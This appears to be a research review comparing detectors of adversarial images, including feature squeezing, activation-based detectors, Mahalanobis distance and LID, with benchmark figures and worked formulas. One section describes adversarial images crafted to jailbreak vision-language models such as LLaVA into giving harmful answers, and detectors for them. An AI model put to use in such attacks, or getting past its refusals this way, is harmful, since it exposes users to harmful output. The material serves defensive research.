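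The results in *Provable Adversarial Detection* suggest that changing the classifier can reduce a detector's accuracy more than changing the attack. The paper trained detectors on attacks against a ResNet-18 and tested them on attacks against a different classifier, FourierNet. On the three attacks that were also in its test of unseen attacks against the ResNet-18, the paper's own method was 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate on FourierNet. Two rival methods that had scored between 71% and 94.5% on the ResNet-18 lost 16.5 to 37 points, and two others were already close to guessing.

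### Adapting an old detector

When a defender changes classifiers, training a new detector from scratch discards everything the old one learned. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep part of what the old detector learned.

The detector uses feature maps from four stages of the classifier. For each stage, it averages each feature map over all positions, and a learned projection turns the averages into a vector of 128 numbers. A small graph network then compares the four vectors, mixes information between similar ones, and computes the suspicion score.

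When the classifier changes, the graph network stays frozen. Only two parts train on the new classifier:

- New projections turn its activations into vectors of the length that the graph network expects.
- A "rectifier" at each stage adds a correction of at most 0.1 to each number in the vector. To choose the correction, it also takes in the old classifier's vector for the same image.

The old classifier therefore has to keep running next to the new one, which is the method's main cost.

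Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested detectors on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a similar collection with fewer labelled photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained the detectors on ordinary PGD images but tested them on four detector-aware attacks, each with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the average AUC for three changes of classifier.

| Change of classifier | Reused unchanged | Trained afresh | Adapted |
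|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

In the unchanged case, the new projections copy the old ones where the sizes match and are random otherwise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the AUCs below 0.5 to the mismatch between the two networks. The attacks probably contribute too, because a mismatched score should rank images correctly about as often as incorrectly, which would give an average AUC near 0.5. An attacker who lowers that score can make adversarial images look cleaner than clean ones, which would bring the AUC below 0.5.

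The rectifiers account for the gain from adaptation. Without them, a detector with new projections and the old graph network reached only 0.819, which is worse than a detector trained from scratch. With them, the adapted detector still classified only 70.8% of images correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the detector trained from scratch classified 66.5% correctly.

Adaptation helped only when there was enough data from the new classifier:

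| Share of training data used | Trained afresh | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.850 | 0.918 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a few examples aren't enough to fit the projections and rectifiers reliably. The short training runs may matter as much. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each detector made five passes through the data, in batches of 128 images. With 1% of the data, that comes to about 20 weight updates on CIFAR-10 and five on STL-10. On SVHN, the detectors made 30 passes, and adaptation scored higher even with 1% of the data, at 0.903 to 0.771.

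The short training runs are also why more data helped so little for the detectors trained from scratch. Each pass used at most 20 batches, so five passes covered no more than 12,800 of the 42,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The adapted detector had an advantage because its graph network had already trained for ten passes on the old classifier. Longer training might narrow the gap on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but the adapted detector's lead was widest on SVHN, where training was longest.

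### Avoiding the protected classifier's activations

A detector that doesn't use the protected classifier's activations doesn't have to change when the classifier changes. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) argues for this approach because new image encoders and new attacks keep appearing. Its detector passes the image through CLIP, regardless of which classifier the system uses, and checks for a shift in CLIP's internal representation. The detector needs only a small set of validation images from the dataset.

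*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) trained a separate detector network on TinyImageNet, then used it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The detector needed 200 clean images from each new dataset to establish what normal scores look like. On CIFAR-100, it performed about as well as the paper's other detectors. Training on 40% of TinyImageNet was enough for the transfer to work.

However, such a detector can't observe what the attack does inside the protected classifier. It works only if the alteration also has a detectable effect on another network, which is less certain for a faint attack tailored to one classifier.

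### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with information from the others. Many designs add a class token, which gathers information from the whole image, and a final linear step computes the logits from this token. The class token after the last layer therefore has the same role as the penultimate activations of a convolutional network, and a small detector can take it as input in the same way.

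*Protego* (2025) trains a detector on the transformer's class token. The detector's AUC was above 0.95 for each of six attacks, tested on three pretrained transformers. The paper overstates what the token holds when it reasons that the token contains all the information in the image, since a standard base-size transformer's class token has 768 numbers and its input image has 150,528. However, the detector needs only the part that the attack disturbs. *Protego* also found that the model attends to different regions in adversarial images than in normal ones.

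Layer Regression and U-CAN, described earlier, also worked on transformers, so the approach isn't limited to convolutional networks. This doesn't show that a detector trained on one kind of network would work on the other. GraphRectify's tests covered only convolutional classifiers. To extend it to transformers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose replacing the pooled feature maps with class tokens or averaged patch tokens.

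### Vision-language models

The goal of an attack on a CLIP-style model is still a wrong label, but models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 take an image and a question and write an answer. An attacker can alter an image to make these models give harmful answers they would otherwise refuse to give, which is known as jailbreaking.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, built a very simple detector for such images, called NEARSIDE. It reads E, the hidden state of the last input token in the last layer of the language model. The detector's only direction is the average difference between adversarial and clean inputs:

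D = (1/n) Σᵢ (Eᵢ,adv − Eᵢ,clean)

The detector flags an input if E · D / ‖D‖ exceeds a threshold, which is the average of this quantity over the training inputs. Like the logistic regression described earlier, it is a linear detector, but its weights come from a subtraction instead of training.

Huang and colleagues made the adversarial images with 5,000 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 32/255. They kept a pair only if the clean image led to a harmless answer and the altered one to a harmful answer. For each model, they used 500 examples for training and three test sets of 500, each with harmful text from a different source. NEARSIDE's accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard, which alters an image in several ways and compares the model's answers, had an accuracy between 46% and 58%. NEARSIDE took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA, about a fortieth of JailGuard's time.

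Accuracy varied widely between test sets. On LLaVA, it ranged from 71% to 94%, and in the worst case NEARSIDE caught only 43% of adversarial inputs. Lowering the threshold would have raised this to 87.6%, so the direction still worked and only the threshold needed to change. The last token's hidden state reflects the question as well as the image, so different questions may be enough to shift the scores.

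Fainter alterations were also harder to detect. On one of the LLaVA test sets, the detection rate was 88.4% when alterations were limited to 32/255, the same limit used in training. In smaller tests of 100 images each, it was 70% at 16/255 and 98% with no limit. This agrees with Metzen and colleagues' finding that detectors trained on larger alterations transfer poorly to smaller ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried to move the direction from one model to the other. They first ran 5,000 clean images with questions through both models, reduced each model's hidden states to 2,048 dimensions, and fitted a linear map between the two sets. Unlike GraphRectify, this method needs no adversarial images for the new model. The table gives average accuracy over the three test sets.

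| Model to protect | Its own direction | Other model's direction, no map | Other model's direction, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 83.1% | 52.8% | 69.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 93.5% | 42.6% | 85.1% |

Without the map, accuracy on individual test sets ranged from 23.9% to 71.0%, so a mismatched detector can work fairly well or be wrong about three times in four. The map recovers much of the loss, so a linear transformation can partly align two models' hidden states. However, the result is sensitive to the number of dimensions. Using 256 dimensions instead of 2,048 raised accuracy on one MiniGPT-4 test set from 77.8% to 87.0% but lowered it on a LLaVA test set from 69.4% to 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

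*HiddenDetect* (2025) needs no training. It measures how far the last token's hidden state points towards refusing the request. In LLaVA v1.6, harmful and harmless requests were mixed together in the early layers and best separated in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones. The method is meant to detect harmful requests, which may reach the model through an image with no adversarial changes to its pixels. It can't replace a tampering detector, because an adversarial image that only causes a wrong description might not move the hidden state towards refusal.

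Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 detector for CLIP-style models uses 43 measurements of how an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts. Of these, 28 summarise the matches within each of seven prompt categories. Others record whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the scores are from the averages for clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A network with about 52,000 parameters, almost as many as Steinberg and Munro's detector has, turns the measurements into a suspicion score.

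When the training and test attacks matched, the trained detector's AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1. A much simpler method, which uses only the probability of the top class, was erratic, with AUCs as low as 0.58, but it beat the trained detector on four of five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet with one of the encoders. It also took only 6 milliseconds per image, while the trained detector took 29 because it has to run the image encoder four times.

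## How does it compare with feature squeezing?

Feature squeezing tends to catch faint alterations and miss strong ones, while several detectors that read activations do the opposite. Feature squeezing needs no trained detector and no access to the classifier's hidden layers, but it has to run the classifier several times on each image.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that an image file holds far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker plenty of room to hide an alteration. Removing some of that detail should barely change the classifier's output on a clean image but may undo an attack, so a large change in the output is a sign of tampering.

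### How feature squeezing works

1. Classify the image and record the class probabilities.
2. Make one or more simplified copies of the image, each with a different "squeezer".
3. Classify each copy with the same classifier.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. This is the L1 distance.
5. Keep the largest distance as the suspicion score.
6. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images.

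Xu and colleagues use three kinds of squeezer. **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 5 bits, the usual 256 levels become 32, spaced about 8 original steps apart. If an attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 102, both values round to the same level and the alteration disappears. If the attacker raises it to 103 instead, it rounds to the next level, so squeezing enlarges the alteration from 3 steps to about 8.

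**Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 pixels. It works well against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, because an extreme value is seldom the median. **Non-local means** averages similar patches from a wider area of the image, which cancels much of the noise but preserves edges.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and gives its squeezed copy (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). The distance is

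|0.90 − 0.15| + |0.08 − 0.80| + |0.02 − 0.05| = 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.50.

Squeezing a clean image might change the classifier's probabilities from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.88, 0.09, 0.03), a distance of 0.04. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is completely certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards.

Because the method keeps the largest distance, one effective squeezer is enough to expose an attack. However, the most damaging squeezer also sets the score of a clean image, which causes false alarms. To limit these, Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded: 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. Squeezing hardly affects black-and-white digits, but 2-by-2 median smoothing alone lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. The distance of 1.50 would raise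 an alarm on all three datasets, and the distance of 0.04 would raise one only on MNIST.

### The original results

These are the 2017 results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset. The detection rates cover only altered images that fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
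| ImageNet | 3 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues describe the false-positive rates as around 5%, but the rate for ImageNet was higher. On CIFAR-10, a stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 1.28%, but the detection rate also fell sharply, to 61.9%.

The tests used eleven attacks, except that they left out DeepFool on MNIST and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, on ImageNet. Six of the attacks were versions of CW that differed in their norm and in the wrong class they aimed for. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught at least 98% of the images from each CW version, but only 77% from DeepFool, 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM. Counting CW once instead of six times, and JSMA once instead of twice, would lower the average detection rate from 84.5% to about 68%. The rates for individual attacks are rough because each attack had only about 50 test images.

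Xu and colleagues were surprised that two of the earlier attacks, FGSM and BIM, were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They suspected that these attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can remove.

If that is right, feature squeezing misses a strong attack because squeezing barely changes the classifier's wrong prediction. Suppose an attacked image gets probabilities of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), with the wrong class at 0.98, and squeezing changes them only to (0.03, 0.95, 0.02). The distance is 0.06, about the same as for a clean image. On CIFAR-10, after median smoothing, the classifier correctly labeled 83% to 88% of CW images, but only 56% of BIM images and 38% of FGSM images.

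### Tests on the same images

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, retested eight detectors against the same static attacks, again counting only successful ones. Feature squeezing detected an average of 94.6% of these attacks on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN and 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a false-positive rate of about 5% on each dataset.

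LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) is the closest of the other seven to a small trained activation detector. It measures how an image's activations are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbours, and trains a logistic regression on the results. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it separately for each attack. NIC (neural-network invariant checking) instead models each layer's activations on clean images and how they relate to the next layer's. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 for PGD attacks with different budgets.

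| PGD budget | Feature squeezing | LID | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 73.6% | 30.5% | 72.2% |
| L2, 0.3125 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 89.1% |
| L2, 0.5 | 45.4% | 78.0% | 97.2% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 8.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 0.2% | 99.2% | 100% |

As the attack gets stronger, feature squeezing fails and LID improves. In the last row, feature squeezing flagged only 0.2% of the adversarial images, a smaller share than the 5.1% of clean images it flagged by mistake. LID was even weaker on faint attacks than the table suggests, because its false-positive rate was between 17% and 23% for the three L2 budgets, compared with less than 2% for the two L∞ budgets. NIC's false-positive rate was 10% throughout, twice that of feature squeezing, which accounts for some of NIC's lead.

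An attack that rotates and shifts the picture adds no fine noise for a squeezer to remove. Feature squeezing also detected only 22.5% of the images from this kind of attack, compared with 94.2% for LID.

A detector that reads activations can still do worse than feature squeezing. DNR, the multi-layer detector that U-CAN builds on, caught an average of 27.2% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a 10% false-positive rate. Feature squeezing caught more at half that false-positive rate. NIC detected 100% of the images from all 21 attack settings on Tiny-ImageNet, whether the attack was faint or strong. Such uniform results raise the suspicion that the adversarial images differed from the clean ones in some way unrelated to the attacks.

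The results changed when Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked the protected classifier with adversarial images made on a substitute classifier. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, LID's detection rate fell from 94.4% to 2.8%, while feature squeezing's rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. They reused the false-positive rates from the first test, so they apparently had not retrained LID on the transferred images. An image made for another network probably disturbs the protected classifier's activations less, which would hurt LID, and gives it a less stable wrong label, which would help feature squeezing.

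### Pixels, edges or activations

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, compared feature squeezing with a different use of activations. They trained simple "surrogate" models, such as support vector machines, to imitate the classifier's predictions. The surrogates learn to predict a class such as cat or dog, not to separate clean images from adversarial ones. The method flags an image in one of three ways: the surrogate and the classifier choose different labels, their probabilities are far apart, or the surrogate has low confidence.

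Feldsar and colleagues gave the surrogates three kinds of input: raw pixels, a summary of the directions of edges in the image, and penultimate activations reduced to their 16 to 64 strongest directions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, raw pixels worked best for comparing labels, and activations worked best for measuring confidence. On CIFAR-10, surrogates that used pixels or edges were too inaccurate to be useful, leaving only activations. This is limited evidence in favour of activations on harder images, because the pixel surrogates failed by classifying the objects poorly, which doesn't show that the pixels contain no trace of an attack.

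The next table compares feature squeezing with a combination of two surrogate methods on CIFAR-10. The two methods, the label comparison and the confidence test, both use activations.

| Attack | Feature squeezing | Surrogates on activations |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 93.9% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 3.2% | 100% |
| BIM, budget 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
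| PGD, budget 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| All attacks | 39.2% | 93.3% |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The paper gives the surrogates' overall rate as 98.26%, but its two summary scores for the same method are consistent only with 93.26%, so 98.26% must be a typo.

Feature squeezing again did better on the attacks that make the smallest changes and failed on the strong ones. On MNIST it beat the surrogates overall, 97.1% to 93.2%, with fewer false alarms. Its success against CW did not carry over to Fashion-MNIST, where it caught only 42.9% of CW images. Feldsar and colleagues had to choose the squeezers for that dataset themselves, so other squeezers might work better.

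### Why the same method scores 85%, 44% and 39%

Feature squeezing's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 84.5% in the original paper, 43.9% in Aldahdooh and colleagues' review, and 39.2% in Feldsar and colleagues' tests. All three used a threshold meant to allow about 5% false positives.

Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the original results. They suggest this may be because they generated the images by attacking a version of the classifier that outputs logits instead of probabilities. The perturbation budgets probably matter more. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by at most 0.016 per pixel value for FGSM and 0.008 for BIM, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest budget that Feldsar and colleagues used for these attacks was 0.1, which is 6 to 12 times as large. Feature squeezing fails quickly as the budget grows, so that difference could account for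 most of the gap.

The choice of measure also affects the comparison. A detection rate of 84.5% with 4.9% false positives is the same as an accuracy of 89.8% on a balanced set. Compared with Steinberg and Munro's 87.0% accuracy on CW, feature squeezing looks worse by the first figure and better by the second. Neither comparison is fair, because the attacks and classifiers differ. Even for CW alone, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an accuracy of 87.5% on CIFAR-10, while Xu and colleagues give detection rates of 98% or more.

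Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe in their 2025 survey that defences often work against particular kinds of attack and that none covers them all. A detector's average performance over several attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. Comparing two detectors is informative only if both are tested on the same images, with the same classifier and the same false-positive rate.

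### What each method needs

| | Feature squeezing | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | None for the threshold, some for choosing squeezers | Needed for training |
| Passes through the classifier | Three or four per image | One per image |
| Access to the classifier | Output probabilities | Hidden activations |
| After a change of classifier | New threshold, perhaps new squeezers | New or adapted detector |
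| Attacks it tends to miss | Strong attacks, rotations and shifts | Faint attacks and unfamiliar ones |

A defender can add feature squeezing to a classifier that runs on someone else's servers, as long as the service returns probabilities for all classes. Using an activation detector requires the cooperation of whoever runs the classifier.

Feature squeezing needs extra passes because the classifier runs on each squeezed copy as well as the original image. The best combinations used two squeezers on MNIST and three on the other datasets. Aldahdooh and colleagues rate feature squeezing as needing the least setup of any detector, since it has nothing to train or store, but they rate its delay per image as moderate. They rate LID as slow to train but fast in use.

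Feature squeezing also needs adversarial images, to choose the squeezers. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on clean images only, but they tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that worked best across all their attacks. Feldsar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by selecting the squeezers with images from one attack at a time. They scored each selection out of 100, using a mean of the detection rate and the share of clean images accepted, with more weight on the clean images. Depending on the attack, the score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.1 to 66.7. Feature squeezing caught CW, JSMA and DeepFool only when the selection had used one of those three. Choosing squeezers using the wrong attack therefore causes much the same problem as training an activation detector on the wrong attack.

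### Measuring the difference inside the network

Jonas and Evans, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, a short paper from 2018, combined squeezing with hidden activations. They put the image and its squeezed copy through the classifier as before, but compared the activations of every layer instead of the final probabilities. The score is the average distance over all n activation layers:

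score = (1/n) Σₗ d(gₗ(x), gₗ(x_squeezed))

Here gₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction.

They tested the method on FGSM, the attack that feature squeezing handled worst, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 0.1. With the false-positive rate below 5%, the best ordinary squeezer caught 12% of the adversarial images and the new score caught 98%. A strong attack can make the classifier give the same wrong label before and after squeezing, with similar final probabilities but quite different activations in the earlier layers.

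Like feature squeezing, the hybrid needs no training and takes its threshold from clean images, but it requires access to every layer, which feature squeezing does not. Jonas and Evans called their results preliminary. They tested one attack on one classifier, with a budget of about 25 of the 255 steps. Other activation-based methods easily detect attacks of that strength. The results do not show whether the hybrid is as strong as feature squeezing against faint attacks such as CW.

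### Image statistics instead of activations

*FeatureLens*, from December 2025, does without the protected classifier altogether. Like an activation detector, it trains a small model on clean and adversarial examples, but the input is a list of 51 statistics computed from the image:

- 9 describe the frequency spectrum, such as how much of the image's energy is in fine detail.
- 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, including a histogram of 36 directions.
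- 2 describe the density of edges and the strength of textures.
- 1 measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

The small model is a support vector machine, a neural network or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The neural network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and roughly 5,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as Steinberg and Munro's detector.

When the training and test attacks matched, XGBoost was at least 99.5% accurate on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet. HSGL, a method that compares which units in the classifier are on or off, was between 98.1% and 98.9% accurate. The gap was wider on attacks outside the training set, where XGBoost averaged between 92.4% and 98.1%, depending on the training attack, and HSGL between 84.4% and 85.7%. Those averages slightly overstate both methods' accuracy on unseen attacks, because they include a mixed test set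 that contains the training attack. The comparison does not include feature squeezing or any small network trained directly on penultimate activations.

*FeatureLens* offers a proof that a flat boundary can separate clean and adversarial images in the space of these statistics, but the proof covers only one clean image and its altered version, and a flat boundary can separate any two different points. A working detector needs a single boundary that separates all clean images from all adversarial ones, and only the experiments provide evidence for that.

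In another test, on images altered to jailbreak vision-language models, detection from image statistics was 86.8% accurate when alterations were limited to 16/255 and 98.2% accurate when they were unlimited. Like the activation detector, it therefore works less well on faint alterations, whereas feature squeezing works less well on strong ones.

The share of energy at middle frequencies and the overall disorder of the spectrum are among the statistics that most influence *FeatureLens*'s decisions. JPEG compression also changes the frequency spectrum, so compressed photographs are a likely source of false alarms here too.

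## How does it compare with Mahalanobis distance and other scores fitted to clean images?

A defender can measure how far an image's hidden activations lie from those of clean images, instead of training a detector on examples of attacks. Mahalanobis distance, the best-known score of this kind, needs no adversarial images in its simplest form. But the versions with the best published results end in a small classifier trained on adversarial images, so they differ from an activation detector only in degree. The main studies of these scores compare them with each other and not with a small detector trained directly on penultimate activations, so we can't tell from them which approach is more accurate.

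### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start with the activations of clean training images. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The matrix records how much activations vary around their class means, and how they vary together. The suspicion score of an image with penultimate activations h is

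s(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The expression after "of" is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is like ordinary squared distance, but differences count for more in directions where clean images vary little.

Suppose a classifier has two penultimate activations and two classes, with the cat mean at (0, 0) and the dog mean at (4, 0). The first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. For an image at (2, 1), the squared distance from the cat mean is

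2²/1 + 1²/0.25 = 4 + 4 = 8.

For an image at (0.5, 0.3), it is

0.5²/1 + 0.3²/0.25 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

| Activations | From the cat mean | From the dog mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.61 | 12.61 | 0.61 |
| (3.6, 0.2) | 13.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the activations of each class follow a bell curve, about 5% of clean images lie more than 6 from their own class mean. A threshold of 6 would flag the first image and accept the other two, even if the third were a cat whose activations an attacker had moved to the middle of the dog class. The score detects images that are far from every class, so it misses an attack that lands close to the wrong class mean.

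Lee and colleagues justify the bell-curve assumption with the form of the classifier's final layer. If every class has a bell curve with the same covariance, the logarithm of the density of class c at h is, up to a constant,

−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + (Σ⁻¹μ_c)·h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are a weight vector times h plus an offset, which is the form of a logit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the activations of a trained classifier might follow such curves. This is only suggestive, because other distributions lead to the same form. They also found that labelling images by the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. That supports where they place the means, but a detector depends on the outer edges of the distribution, which this result hardly tests.

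The cancelled term measures how extreme the activations are overall, which has no effect on the class probabilities. This also helps explain why the distance can reveal an attack.

### The full method

The complete detector of Lee and colleagues uses several layers and adds two refinements:

1. At each chosen layer, average every feature map over its positions, then compute the class means and shared covariance from clean training images.
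2. For a new image, find the nearest class mean at that layer.
3. Change every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to that mean.
4. Run the changed image through the classifier and measure its distance again.
5. Combine the distances from all the layers with a logistic regression.

Step 3 is the fast gradient sign method in reverse, since it makes the image look more normal. This step helps if clean images move closer to their class than abnormal ones do. It also makes the detector slower, because each layer needs its own gradient and second pass.

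Lee and colleagues tested these refinements on out-of-distribution images, not adversarial ones, by showing pictures of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a 5% false-positive rate, the basic score detected 54.5% of these pictures. Adding only the pixel change raised this to 92.3%, adding only the extra layers raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%.

Step 5 is a small learned classifier, a logistic regression. For adversarial detection, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10% of the test images and their altered versions, all labeled. A linear activation detector learns from the same kind of labels. With five layers, the logistic regression has six parameters, while a linear detector on 512 activations has 513. Having fewer parameters limits how closely it can fit one attack's traces, but its weights still depend on which attack the defender chose for training.

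### What the Gaussian assumption buys and costs

A Gaussian (bell-curve) model is easy to fit because means and covariances are just averages. If the defender uses a single layer and doesn't change the image's pixels, clean images are enough to fit the model and set the threshold. The distance also rises whether an attack pushes an activation up or down, while a linear detector's score rises in only one of those cases.

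The Mahalanobis model has few parameters, as is usually claimed, only in comparison with a model that fits a separate covariance matrix to each class. For 512 activations and ten classes, the means contain 5,120 numbers and the shared covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which together are more than twice the size of Steinberg and Munro's whole detector. Separate matrices would have 1.3 million entries. On CIFAR-100, they would also need a correction to work, because each class has 500 training images, too few for a 512-by-512 covariance matrix to be invertible.

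Using one covariance matrix for all classes makes false-alarm rates uneven when some classes vary more than others. Suppose that, in two dimensions, one class has a variance of 0.5 in each direction, another has 1.5, and the defender uses the average, 1, for both. With a threshold of 6 on the squared distance, the detector would flag about 0.2% of clean images from the first class and 14% from the second. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class would largely correct this.

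Even a shared matrix may have no inverse. *Igeood* (2022), which describes a related method for out-of-distribution images, notes that this is common and that the method then uses a pseudo-inverse. A pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the clean training images don't vary. If a unit is always off for clean images and an attack switches it on, the score ignores the change. A detector trained on examples of that attack could use the change.

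### Other scores fitted to clean images

**Kernel density** drops the assumption that each class forms a single bell curve. In the method of Feinman and colleagues, the density around an image with penultimate activations h and predicted class t is

K(h) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images of class t. Every nearby training image adds almost 1 and every distant one almost nothing, so a low total is suspicious. The bandwidth σ sets how near is near. If it is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training image and gaps in between; if it is too large, it blurs the shape of the class. The method can represent a class with several clusters, but it has to keep the activations of all the training images, and it uses plain distance, which lets the most variable directions dominate.

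Feinman and colleagues tracked the density as an iterative attack altered handwritten digits. The density for the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. Continuing the attack past this point can therefore make the image look more normal for its new class. Their full detector combines density with how much the output varies when random units are switched off. It reached an AUC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, with noisy images counted as clean.

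**Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID)** measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours, and in five dimensions it takes in 32 times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

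LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

The estimate is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 7.6 for neighbours at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4. The second is higher because in many dimensions most of the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can move an image in any direction, including off the low-dimensional surface where realistic images lie. The moved image's neighbours then probably come from several parts of the data, which together span more dimensions than any one part. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the normal point's LID is 1.53 and the adversarial point's is 4.36. LID can therefore separate some points that kernel density can't.

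To build a detector, Ma and colleagues compute LID at every layer and train a classifier on the values for normal, noisy and adversarial images. They look for neighbours in random batches of training images rather than the whole set, and 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 images were enough.

How well LID detects adversarial images depends on how the attacker made them. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found it ineffective on images made with a different network, which agrees with the collapse in performance that Aldahdooh and colleagues later measured.

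**Density tests that compare class probabilities** look for a conflict between an image's activations and its label. *When Not to Classify* (2017) fits a density model to the clean activations of each class and uses the models to calculate a second set of class probabilities, P. It compares them with the classifier's own probabilities, Q, and flags the image if the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c),

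exceeds a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives an altered cat a 95% probability of being a dog, while the density models give it only 30%. The divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.95), or about 1.5. If the density models had given 90%, it would have been about 0.02. The test relies on the mismatch that Carrara and colleagues predicted between an adversarial image's label and its activations, which may stay too typical of the original class.

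This test needs no adversarial images. A later version, *When Not to Classify* (2018), models pairs of activations instead of estimating one large distribution. A layer with 512 activations has 130,816 pairs. The method gives more weight to activations with strong connections to the next layer and combines evidence from several layers by taking the largest value.

### Retraining the classifier to suit the score

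All the scores above leave the classifier unchanged. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) changes the classifier's training so that clean images occupy a smaller region, which makes departures from that region easier to detect with kernel density.

Ordinary cross-entropy training rewards a high probability for the correct class, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. Reverse cross-entropy trains the network to give the lowest probability to the correct class and equal probabilities to all the wrong ones. Reversing the signs of the logits after training gives the correct class the highest probability, so the network works as an ordinary classifier.

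The benefit comes from treating the wrong classes equally. If a classifier has ten classes and the nine wrong ones must all have the same logit, the activations have to satisfy eight equations of the form

(wⱼ − wₖ)·h + (bⱼ − bₖ) = 0.

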